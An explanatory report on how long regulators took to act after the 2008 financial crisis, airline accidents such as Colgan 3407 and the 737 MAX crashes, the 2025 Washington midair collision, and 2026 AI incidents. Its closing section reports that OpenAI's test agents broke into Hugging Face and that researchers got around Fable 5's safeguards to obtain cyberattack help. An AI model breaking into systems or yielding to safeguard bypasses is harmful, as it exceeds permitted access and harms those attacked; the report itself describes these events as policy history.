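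A financial crisis, like the failure of a complex technology, can involve products that regulators do not fully understand. Before 2008, banks pooled home loans into securities, divided these into layers of differing risk, and repackaged some of the layers into new securities. Firms also sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, with little public record of who owed what to whom. Investors relied heavily on credit ratings, and regulators could not easily see how one firm's failure would affect the others. Anyone writing rules for these products first had to learn how they worked, often from the companies that sold them.

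### The short-selling ban

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the SEC issued its first emergency order two days later. The order targeted "naked" short selling. A short seller ordinarily borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A naked short seller has not borrowed the shares and may fail to deliver them. On September 19 the SEC went further and banned short selling in the shares of 799 financial companies, because it feared that short sellers were driving down prices and frightening the trading partners on whom these companies depended.

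The SEC (2008) used a power in the Securities Exchange Act that let it impose the short-selling ban immediately, but for no more than 30 calendar days. The first order ran until October 2. The agency then extended it to the third business day after Congress enacted an expected rescue law, or October 17 at the latest (Posner, 2008, *SEC extends emergency orders re short sales and issuer repurchases*). President George W. Bush signed the law on October 3, and the ban ended on October 8.

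Financial shares rose sharply on the ban's first morning, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC temporarily bans ‘short selling’ in 799 financial stocks* (2008) reported. The government was also preparing its rescue of the banks that week, so the rise is poor evidence that the ban worked. Later research was mostly unfavorable. In *Shackling Short Sellers* (2013), Boehmer, Jones and Zhang found that short selling of large companies' shares fell by about 77 percent with no apparent effect on prices, while trading conditions became much worse for all but the smallest companies. Beber and Pagano compared bans in 30 countries and found that they made shares harder to trade and failed to support prices, except possibly those of American financial companies. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, had already said at the end of 2008 that the commission would not impose such a ban again.

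The first order came after two days, compared with 40 after Three Mile Island. But these orders restricted trading in bank shares, not the lending and borrowing that had caused the crisis. The order on naked short selling outlasted the ban because the SEC turned the order's delivery requirement into a temporary rule in October 2008 and a permanent one in July 2009.

### From Lehman to signature

Congress also moved quickly at first. Its rescue law came 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy and authorized up to $700 billion, originally to buy troubled assets from banks. The law dealt mainly with keeping the financial system running and left broader regulation for later.

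Obama won the election that November, and his administration proposed its overhaul in June 2009, nine months after the bankruptcy. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, steered eight bills through the committee and then combined them, according to his *President Obama Signs Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010). The Law Librarians' Society of Washington's *Dodd-Frank Legislative History* lists the combined bill at 1,279 pages when Frank introduced it on December 2. It had grown to 1,705 pages when the House passed it nine days later.

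The House passed its bill 223 to 202, and the Senate passed its own version 59 to 39 on May 20, 2010, according to Ballotpedia's *Dodd-Frank Act* and the timeline of Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigned for the law. The final text received 60 votes in the Senate in July, exactly the number needed to end debate.

The count rises from 674 days to 857 if it starts on March 16, 2008, when JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve (the Fed). It rises to 1,206 days, or more than three years and three months, if it starts on April 2, 2007, when the mortgage lender New Century Financial filed for bankruptcy.

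Bear Stearns is a fairer starting point than Lehman, the usual choice, because by March 2008 the government knew enough about the danger to support the sale of an investment bank that it did not insure. The FDA similarly knew about thalidomide months before the public did. The case for starting with the mortgage lender failures of 2007 is weaker because such lenders can fail without threatening the rest of the financial system, and few officials at the time expected these failures to threaten it.

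### Sarbanes–Oxley

Congress had responded to the previous financial scandal much faster. On June 25, 2002, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had hidden about $3.8 billion in expenses. Two days later the SEC ordered the heads of nearly a thousand large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. On July 30, 35 days after the disclosure, President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the regulation of auditors and corporate accounts.

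Congress had done most of the work on Sarbanes–Oxley before WorldCom's disclosure. The energy company Enron had gone bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting scandal. The House passed a bill in April 2002, and a Senate committee approved a stronger one a week before WorldCom's announcement. Sarbanes–Oxley became law 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy. Much like the Washington Post story on thalidomide, WorldCom's disclosure got a bill moving that might otherwise have stalled. Sarbanes–Oxley also had a narrower subject than Dodd–Frank and faced far less opposition, passing its final Senate vote 99 to 0.

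Compliance with Section 404 of Sarbanes–Oxley took longer. The section required companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting and have an outside auditor check the result. Large companies had to start with fiscal years ending in late 2004, but the SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for small companies, and Dodd–Frank permanently exempted them from it in 2010. Under the strict definition, this part of Sarbanes–Oxley therefore never reached full compliance.

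### The rules Dodd–Frank required

Some parts of Dodd–Frank needed no further rules, including the government's new power to wind down large financial firms. But American Banker's *Dodd-Frank* reported that the law left most of the hard work to some 30 agencies. According to *Dodd Frank Turns 5* (Rosenberg, 2015), the law was just over 800 pages long and had led to 22,296 pages of rulemaking by its fifth anniversary.

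The law firm Davis Polk kept a running count of the rules. The table draws on Tahyar's *One-Year Anniversary Dodd-Frank Rulemaking Progress Report* (2011), Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), theMReport's summary of the 2015 figures in *Dodd-Frank*, and Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). A rule counts as overdue if its deadline had passed and the agency had not finished it.

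| Date | Required rules finished | Deadlines passed | Rules overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 13% | 163 | 130 (80%) |
| July 2013 | 158 of 398 (40%) | 279 | 172 (62%) |
| July 2015 | 247 of 390 (63%) | 271 | 79 (29%) |
| July 2016 | 274 of 390 (70%) | 271 | 61 (23%) |

The totals changed because Davis Polk revised its count of the rules the law required. The count also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a rule that reshaped a market.

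The 2011 figure makes the delay look worse than it was, because 104 of the 130 overdue rules had missed deadlines that fell on two days that July. Congress had given agencies about a year to write dozens of rules at once, including most of those for swaps. In GAO's 2009 sample, even one ordinary SEC rule took about a year on average. Regulators also held more than 1,700 meetings with market participants in the first year. In July 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' nominations of directors because the agency had not properly weighed the rule's economic effects. That ruling gave agencies good reason to spend more time on economic analysis.

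The deadlines may still have helped. By July 2013, agencies had finished 38 percent of the rules whose deadlines had passed and 43 percent of the others. Three years later, they had finished 77 percent of the rules whose deadlines had passed and 54 percent of the others. Congress may have set deadlines for the rules it cared about most, so the deadlines may not have caused the difference. But the figures are consistent with what happened with OSHA's chemical safety standard, where a missed deadline made the work harder to abandon.

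In July 2015, agencies had yet to propose 83 of the rules Dodd–Frank required, and a year later they had yet to propose 80. Some sections of the act still have no rule. In August 2026 the Fed published a proposal that would implement two of them, which cover banks' dealings with their own executives, directors and major shareholders, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Proposes Comprehensive Reforms To Rules On Lending To Insiders* (2026). Comments are due by November 4.

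### The Volcker rule

Section 619 of the act, called the Volcker Rule after the former Fed chairman Paul Volcker, barred banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) and from owning hedge funds and private equity funds. It allowed exceptions for activities such as buying securities to sell to customers and offsetting existing risks. These exceptions made the rule hard to write because the same purchase can serve a customer, reduce a risk or be a bet with the bank's money.

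The ban was due to take effect on July 21, 2012, whether or not the agencies had finished the details. The agencies received thousands of comment letters before then, and the Fed confirmed that banks would have two more years to comply, according to WatersTechnology's *Fed Confirms Two-Year Conformance Period for Volcker Rule* (2012). Five agencies issued the final text on December 10, 2013, more than two years after its statutory deadline and almost five years and three months after Lehman failed.

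On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2013) moved the general compliance date to July 21, 2015. A year later, the Federal Reserve (2014) gave banks until July 2016 to deal with older fund investments and said it intended to add another year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Volcker Rule* (2014) noted that banks might be able to keep some hard-to-sell investments until July 21, 2022. The lag to full compliance could therefore reach 13 years and 10 months. A long phase-in made some sense for these funds, since investors often cannot withdraw their money early and a forced sale could bring a poor price.

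The agencies started revising the Volcker Rule well before that last date. WilmerHale's *Financial Regulators Issue Proposed Rulemaking Revising Volcker Rule Restrictions and Compliance Requirements* (2018) describes the changes they proposed in the spring of 2018. The version they adopted in 2019 kept the most demanding compliance program only for banks with at least $20 billion in trading assets.

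Economists dispute how much proprietary trading contributed to the crisis. Careless mortgage lending had a much clearer role. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd–Frank created, issued a rule requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay. The rule took effect in January 2014, almost five years and four months after Lehman's bankruptcy.

### Section 956 and bankers' pay

Section 956 required six agencies to write, by April 21, 2011, a joint rule against bonuses that encourage bankers to take inappropriate risks. The section applies to financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets.

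The six agencies published their first proposal for the incentive-based compensation rule on April 14, 2011, a week before the deadline. In 2016 they published a second, which the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) describes as a revision of the first, but they finalized neither. Four of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again in 2024, without the Fed and the SEC. Fed chairman Jerome Powell testified that he first wanted to understand what problem the rule would solve, and the SEC was waiting for the Fed, according to Thomson Reuters.

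The proposal never appeared in the Federal Register because all six agencies had to approve it. On March 3, 2025, the FDIC (2025), which insures bank deposits, withdrew its staff's authority to publish the text. The rule was more than 14 years late by that September, when *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reported that the SEC had moved it to its long-term agenda.

Thomson Reuters attributes the long delay to strong opposition from banks. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but opposition could succeed more easily because all six agencies had to agree, so one refusal was enough to stop the rule. Five agencies did finish the Volcker rule, but that ban would have taken effect without them, whereas section 956 restricts nobody until the agencies act.

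### The 2018 rollback and the bank failures of 2023

Congress partly reversed Dodd–Frank with the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which President Trump signed on May 24, 2018. Dodd–Frank had imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law raised the general threshold to $250 billion, although the Fed could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. The law also exempted most small banks from the Volcker rule.

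Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed on March 10, 2023. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic on May 1. In a review the Fed published in April, Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, concluded that the 2018 law and the Fed's changes in applying it had weakened standards and discouraged supervisors from acting firmly. He found that Silicon Valley Bank would not have had enough cash and easily sold assets to meet the earlier requirement.

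Defenders of the rollback argued that the older rules might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had lost money on bonds as interest rates rose, while the Fed's main stress tests at the time had assumed that rates would fall. Supervisors had also identified serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank correct them quickly. Barney Frank, who was on Signature's board by then, denied that the higher threshold had caused Signature's failure. The rollback probably left Silicon Valley Bank more vulnerable, but customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the earlier requirement might not have covered a run that fast.

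Regulators responded in July 2023 with a plan to make large banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The plan would have raised capital requirements by about 20 percent, according to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes*. The agencies never finished it, and in March 2026 they proposed a replacement that would lower requirements. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the reduction at up to 4.8 percent for the largest banks and up to 5.2 percent for large regional banks, the group that had included Silicon Valley Bank. The proposal, issued seventeen and a half years after Lehman failed, is also meant to implement international reforms that followed the 2008 crisis.

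## Airline accidents: Colgan Air 3407 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA writes most safety rules for American airlines by itself, so it never faced the deadlock that stopped six agencies from limiting bankers' pay. It was still slow to write new rules after Colgan Air 3407 crashed in February 2009. Congress passed a law within 18 months, but the FAA issued the last of the main rules under it more than 12 years after the crash. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued a binding directive nine days later. That directive was still in force in March 2019, when a second 737 MAX crashed after a similar malfunction.

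### The Colgan crash and the 2010 act

Colgan was a regional airline that flew some of Continental's shorter routes. On the night of February 12, 2009, the crew of flight 3407 failed to notice that the plane was losing speed as it approached Buffalo, New York. A device shook the control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift, but the pilots responded incorrectly and lost control (FAA, 2013). The plane hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The NTSB criticized the crew's handling of the plane and their failure to follow cockpit rules, and questioned whether their training was adequate.

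The FAA began with a "Call to Action" in June 2009, which urged airlines to adopt voluntary safety programs and to check pilots' records more thoroughly before hiring them. In February 2010, six days after the NTSB released its final report, the FAA asked for public comments on whether first officers, the pilots second in command, needed better qualifications.

President Obama signed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act on August 1, 2010, 535 days after the Colgan crash. Congress had attached the reforms to an extension of FAA programs that it needed to pass anyway, much as it had put the right-to-know act into the Superfund renewal.

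The new requirement that ticket sellers disclose which airline would fly the plane needed no FAA rule, but most of the other reforms depended on the agency. The deadlines in the table come from *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act* (2013), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

| Reform | Deadline for final rule | Final rule published | Time since the crash | Main compliance date |
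|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot rest | August 1, 2011 | January 4, 2012 | 2 years 10 months | January 4, 2014 |
| First officers' qualifications | August 1, 2012 | July 15, 2013 | 4 years 5 months | August 1, 2013 |
| Crew training | October 1, 2011 | November 12, 2013 | 4 years 9 months | March 12, 2019 |
| Safety management systems | August 1, 2012 | January 8, 2015 | 5 years 10 months | March 2018 |
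| Mentoring and professional development | August 1, 2013 | February 25, 2020 | 11 years | April 27, 2023 |
| Pilot records database | None in the 2010 act | June 10, 2021 | 12 years 3 months | September 9, 2024 |

The rest rule set a single system of limits for passenger airlines. A pilot's permitted hours depended on the time of day the first flight began, the number of flights and the time zones crossed. The FAA had last changed its limits in 1985, and it never finalized the new ones it proposed in 1995. It published the rest rule 17 months after the act, which was quick for the agency. But it exempted cargo airlines because of the cost, and gave passenger airlines two years to comply.

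### Why the other rules took longer

The FAA had proposed a new rule on crew training in January 2009, a month before the crash. Airlines objected that it prescribed hours of training rather than focusing on the skills pilots most needed. The agency published a second proposal in May 2011, which required more thorough practice in recognizing and recovering from stalls, and extra training for pilots who performed poorly. It then spent more than eight months reviewing the comments. It issued the final rule two years and one month after the deadline and gave airlines until 2019 to comply with the main new requirements. This was probably the reform closest to the accident's immediate cause, a mishandled stall, and full compliance took just over ten years.

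Claims Journal (2013) described the Inspector General's audit as an account of regulators struggling against substantial industry opposition. The auditors also blamed the FAA for giving too little guidance to airlines and to its own inspectors. One regional airline designed a program to help its first officers earn the advanced certificate that the new law would require. The local FAA office approved the program, then withdrew approval the day before it was due to start because headquarters had not issued national guidance. The airline waited almost 11 months for the same office to approve it again.

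Airlines also considered it risky to spend money on mentoring or professional development programs for pilots before they knew what the FAA would require. Seven of the nine airlines that the auditors visited had no formal mentoring program, and none had a professional development program. Regional airlines added that their pilots left too quickly for mentoring to be worth the cost. The FAA spent years trying to balance the costs and benefits, and finished the mentoring rule six and a half years late.

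Safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and addressing risks before they cause an accident, had broader support. By the time of the audit, 80 of the 84 airlines covered had joined a voluntary trial. The remaining disputes were over whether small airlines could afford a system designed for large ones, and whether lawyers could use the data it collected against airlines. The second concern was reasonable, since employees may stop reporting mistakes if the reports end up in court.

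The FAA defended its record by saying that more than 90 percent of airlines voluntarily used programs for reporting safety problems or analyzing flight data, according to the safety magazine ISHN. But in January 2012, only 12 percent of airlines with 15 or fewer aircraft had a program to collect and analyze flight data, compared with 92 percent of those with more than 50. The equipment was expensive, and the FAA had dropped a demonstration project for smaller companies because it lacked funding. Voluntary programs were therefore a poor substitute for the missing rules at small airlines.

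The pilot records database took the longest. Colgan had not known about all of the captain's failed flight tests when it hired him, and Congress wanted airlines to be able to look up an applicant's full history. The FAA started developing the database by October 2010, as the 2010 act required, but the act set no date for putting it into use. In 2016 Congress added a deadline of April 30, 2017, which the FAA missed by more than four years.

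Part of the trouble was technical. Airlines kept training records for at least five years, and some kept them indefinitely, but the information they recorded varied. The database also had to include state driving records, which the national register matched to pilots by name and physical description. In a one-week test, the FAA requested information on 3,000 pilots and received about 900 possible matches, of which fewer than 20 were correct.

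Pilots and airlines also objected to sharing examiners' comments, which pilots considered subjective. Some FAA officials feared that airlines would tell examiners to stop writing comments, leaving the database with less information than the old paper files. The FAA issued the final rule in 2021, phased in the reporting of past records, and kept the previous system running alongside the new one until September 2024. Full compliance was required almost 15 years and seven months after the Colgan crash.

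### The 1,500-hour requirement

The FAA had a stronger incentive to finish the rule on first officers. Congress had required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of license, by August 2, 2013, whether or not the FAA issued a rule. Captains already needed this certificate, which requires 1,500 hours of flying, but first officers needed only a commercial license and 250 hours.

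Congress also let the FAA give credit for academic training in place of some of the hours. If the agency missed its deadline, the full 1,500-hour requirement would take effect without that credit. At two regional airlines that the auditors visited, more than 75 percent of first officers did not yet have the certificate. The FAA published its rule on July 15, 2013, less than three weeks before the deadline, and skipped the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The final version let military pilots qualify as first officers with 750 hours, holders of a bachelor's degree in aviation with 1,000, and holders of a two-year aviation degree with 1,250.

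The Colgan captain had about 3,400 flight hours and the first officer about 2,200, so the 1,500-hour minimum would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit, although the first officer lacked the required certificate. Airlines argued that the quality and type of a pilot's experience should count for more than the total, since someone can build hours by towing banners in good weather without learning how to fly an airliner in ice. Regional airlines also blamed the requirement for a shortage of pilots and for cuts in service to small towns.

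The critics' best evidence is the FAA's own analysis. The agency estimated that the statutory certificate requirement would cost $6.4 billion, or $2.2 billion in present value, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for it. The reduced-hour routes saved about $2.3 billion of that cost. By contrast, the agency expected $577 million in benefits, at a cost of $313 million, from the training it had added on its own initiative, which included a simulator course and training on the specific aircraft a pilot would fly.

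The pilots' unions and the families of the Colgan victims reply that the requirement was not meant only to exclude those two pilots. A first officer may have to take over from the captain, so they want first officers to have dealt with bad weather, equipment failures and difficult decisions before carrying passengers. They also note that fewer than five passengers died in accidents on American passenger airlines between the Colgan crash and January 2025, whereas several crashes in the previous decade had each killed dozens of people.

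That record is good evidence for the reforms as a group but weak evidence for the 1,500-hour requirement, because rest limits, stall training, better data and new equipment all came in over the same years. The FAA's finding is not conclusive either, because fatal crashes are so rare that an agency could easily fail to identify one that more hours would have prevented. On balance, the additional training has better support than the number 1,500, which Congress took from the existing certificate.

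The 1,500-hour requirement has nonetheless lasted. In 2022 the FAA refused a request from Republic Airways to hire graduates of its own academy with 750 flight hours, and Congress left the requirement unchanged when it renewed the agency's programs in 2024.

### The first 737 MAX directive

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was a 737 MAX 8, a new version of Boeing's most popular airliner. Boeing had added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the plane handle like earlier versions. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. On flight 610 the sensor gave false readings, and the pilots repeatedly counteracted MCAS until they lost control. Boeing had not described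 MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

On November 7, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order about an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual for when the tail kept pushing the nose down. Pilots were to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail and adjust the tail with a hand-turned wheel instead. The directive did not name MCAS or require any change to the plane. Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days later and began working on new software.

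The FAA had some grounds for thinking this would be enough. A different crew had flown the same plane the night before, with the same faulty reading, and had landed safely after using those switches. Investigators had also found problems with the plane's maintenance. But a third pilot riding in the cockpit had helped the earlier crew, so their flight was weak evidence that two pilots could cope on their own.

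By early December the FAA had estimated that if Boeing did not correct MCAS, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly. The estimate covered some 4,800 planes over about 45 years, which works out to one fatal crash every three years. The House Transportation Committee made the analysis public a year later.

Airlines had received fewer than 400 of those planes, so the same figures implied a much lower risk over the next few months. By this estimate, the design was clearly unacceptable in the long run, but there seemed to be time to fix it, and the FAA let the planes keep flying. Whether that decision was reasonable depended almost entirely on the assumption that crews would fail only once in a hundred times. If they failed more often, there was much less time than there seemed to be.

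### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A sensor had again given a false reading, and MCAS had pushed the nose down. This time the pilots switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but the plane was by then flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

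Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but complained that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. Both points help explain why the directive failed. It left the faulty design in place and relied on pilots to diagnose the problem within seconds, while several alarms sounded, and then carry out a procedure that worked only if they also controlled their speed. Slow compliance was not the problem, because the directive had bound every American operator within days and foreign regulators had generally adopted it.

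China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA said on March 12 that it had no basis for grounding the plane. On March 13, Canada grounded it after reviewing satellite data on the crashed flight's path. The FAA followed that afternoon, citing evidence from the crash site and similar satellite data. Its order came three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

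| Date | Step | Days since Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|
| November 7, 2018 | Emergency directive on pilot procedures | 9 |
| March 10, 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes | 132 |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX | 135 |
| November 18, 2020 | The FAA lifts the grounding and requires changes to the plane | 751 |
| December 27, 2020 | President Trump signs the certification reform act | 790 |

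The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA proposed a directive on the necessary changes in August 2020, took public comments, and issued the final version on November 18. Before a plane could carry passengers again, its owner had to install software that compared both sensors and limited MCAS to a single activation that pilots could always overcome. The owner also had to separate some wiring and test the sensors. Pilots needed new training, including simulator time.

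The 737 MAX needed no compliance deadline because unmodified planes could not fly. As with the reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island, every day of delay cost the company money. Under the Colgan reforms, airlines instead saved money for as long as the FAA was late in issuing the rules.

The FAA moved faster after the next 737 MAX emergency. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 planes until airlines had inspected them. A missing panel was much easier to recognize than a software error, but the agency was also far less willing to wait for certainty.

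### The 2020 certification act

The grounding dealt with only one model. The FAA's process for approving new aircraft had allowed Boeing to underestimate the danger of MCAS, partly because Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. Congress addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, part of a spending law that President Trump signed on December 27, 2020. That was 790 days after the Lion Air crash and 658 days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Lion Air is the better starting point because the FAA knew about the defect within weeks of that crash, although Congress showed much more interest after the second.

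Some provisions of the act needed no new regulation. For example, from January 2022 the FAA had to approve each employee a manufacturer chose for this delegated work.

Other parts of the act took longer. It required large aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems like those the airlines already had. The FAA proposed the rule in January 2023 and published the final version on April 26, 2024, almost five and a half years after the Lion Air crash. In August 2024 the agency finished a rule on how manufacturers must assess the ways a large aircraft's systems could fail. The act had called for such changes, but the rule drew heavily on recommendations an advisory committee had made nearly two decades before Congress took up the MAX crashes.

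The most contentious part of the act concerned cockpit alerts. In each crash, a single bad sensor set off several warnings at once, and the pilots had to work out which one mattered. Most modern airliners have a central system that ranks warnings and shows pilots what to do first, but the 737 does not. The act barred the FAA from approving any new airliner without such a system after December 27, 2022. Boeing expected approval of the two remaining 737 MAX versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, before then.

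Boeing did not get the MAX 7 and MAX 10 certified by December 27, 2022, after which newly certified airliners needed a modern cockpit alerting system, and it asked Congress for an exemption. Boeing argued that pilots who switched between versions of the 737 would be safer if the alerts worked the same way in each, and its chief executive suggested that the company might cancel the MAX 10. Families of the crash victims opposed any change to the requirement. Congress exempted both planes in a spending law signed on December 29, two days after the deadline.

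In return, Congress required two safety improvements for every 737 MAX, including those already flying. One is an additional check on the sensor readings that had wrongly triggered MCAS, and the other is a way for pilots to silence false stall and speed warnings. Once the FAA approves the MAX 10, Boeing must include both in new planes within one year, and every MAX that airlines fly has to have them within three.

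Boeing had a serious point about consistency, and the two improvements will reach far more planes than the original requirement would have. But Congress replaced a fixed date with a schedule that depends on when the FAA approves the MAX 10, so any delay in certification also delays the deadlines. Owners of existing tankers failed to get the double-hull deadlines moved, which were also written into law, while Boeing succeeded with a deadline that threatened a single manufacturer's planes, hundreds of which airlines had already ordered.

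### The Washington midair collision

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Two days later, the FAA (2025) restricted helicopter flights over that stretch of the river.

The NTSB reported in March that a helicopter following its assigned route at the maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below a plane approaching one of the runways. FAA data covering a little over three years showed that a helicopter and a plane had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. The FAA therefore had the evidence to close the route before the collision, and the two-day lag does not include the years in which it left the route open.

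The NTSB urged the FAA to ban helicopters from part of the route whenever planes were using that runway. The FAA (2025) went further, announcing on March 14 that it was closing that part of the route permanently and keeping nonessential helicopter flights away from the airport. In May, two passenger jets had to abandon their landings because of another Black Hawk, and the FAA suspended the Army's training flights in the area, according to CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights*.

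The FAA was still imposing the restrictions through temporary notices, which it kept renewing and revising. Its *Flight Restrictions in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA)* (2026) replaced them with a permanent regulation on January 23, 2026, six days before the first anniversary of the collision. The regulation allows exceptions for purposes such as medical emergencies, active law enforcement, national security and transporting the president. When a helicopter flying under an exception enters the area, controllers must restrict the use of the affected runways.

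The FAA made the regulation effective immediately and invited comments afterward. It argued that there could be another collision if the temporary restriction lapsed during the comment period. This argument is somewhat unconvincing, because the agency could have invited comments at any time in 2025 while the temporary restriction stayed in force. But the rule probably surprised few people, since it mostly continued what the FAA had been doing for a year.

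### The ROTOR and ALERT bills

The restrictions cover one airport, but Congress has been trying to write a national requirement for equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. Most planes in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but not ADS-B In, which receives broadcasts from other aircraft. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), but the FAA has not required it. The Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position, because the military had an exception for security reasons. It was on a training flight, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

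Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Rotorcraft Operations Transparency and Oversight Reform (ROTOR) Act in July 2025. It would require wider use of both systems and close the loophole for military flights. The Senate passed it unanimously in December with the Pentagon's support. Just before the House voted in February 2026, the Pentagon withdrew that support, citing costs and security risks (Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*).

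House leaders brought up the ROTOR Act under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short, 264 to 133. Representative Sam Graves of Missouri objected that the bill tied the industry to one technology and addressed too few of the NTSB's recommendations, according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*.

Graves and other House leaders had their own bill, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency (ALERT) Act, which they said covered all 50 recommendations. The NTSB disagreed until the House leaders amended it. The House passed the bill in April by 396 to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. The bill would give the military until 2031 to install collision-prevention equipment, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and some other aircraft.

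Families of the victims thought the House bill relied on equipment that manufacturers were not ready to sell. They predicted that airlines would ask for waivers and that Congress would then face pressure to postpone the requirement. Boeing's exemption from the cockpit alerting deadline is a recent example of such relief. The ROTOR Act relies on ADS-B In, which already exists, but the Act's opponents reasonably argued that a mandate written around today's equipment could become outdated. OSHA's inspectors had given a similar warning about prescriptive rules for chemical plants.

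On November 17, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that any aircraft required to carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In. The pilots' union wants the equipment built into the cockpit, with visible and audible alarms, because a portable device is easier to overlook. The negotiators had not settled what the military must do, and AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* noted that they did not yet have a text. The agreement came 657 days after the collision, already four months longer than Congress took to pass the Colgan reforms.

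Cruz hopes to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Army planned to resume training flights near the airport in December 2026 but postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected. AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* reports that the Army is now aiming for January, although the FAA had not received a formal request and says it will review the flights' safety before allowing them.

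## The AI incidents of 2026 and what has become binding since

Unlike airliners, which the FAA must approve before they can carry passengers, AI models need no federal approval before release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. It lifted the order 18 days later. On July 11, AI agents that its rival OpenAI was testing began breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. By December 4, 141 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the federal government had responded with investigations, proposed bills and a voluntary accord, but no new safety law or rule that binds American AI developers.

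### The order against Fable 5

Federal oversight of frontier models, those whose general capabilities are at or near the highest available, was supposed to be voluntary. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before a wider release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). In May the White House had called off the signing of a nearly identical order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Both the signed order and the May version expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or government approval before release.

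A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, was the same model with some safeguards removed. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic said this left it no choice but to disable both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its less powerful models stayed available.

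Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. Anthropic said the letter did not detail the government's concern, but that officials had told the company they acted after learning of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would get similar help from models the government had not acted against, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a clear and transparent process for doing so.

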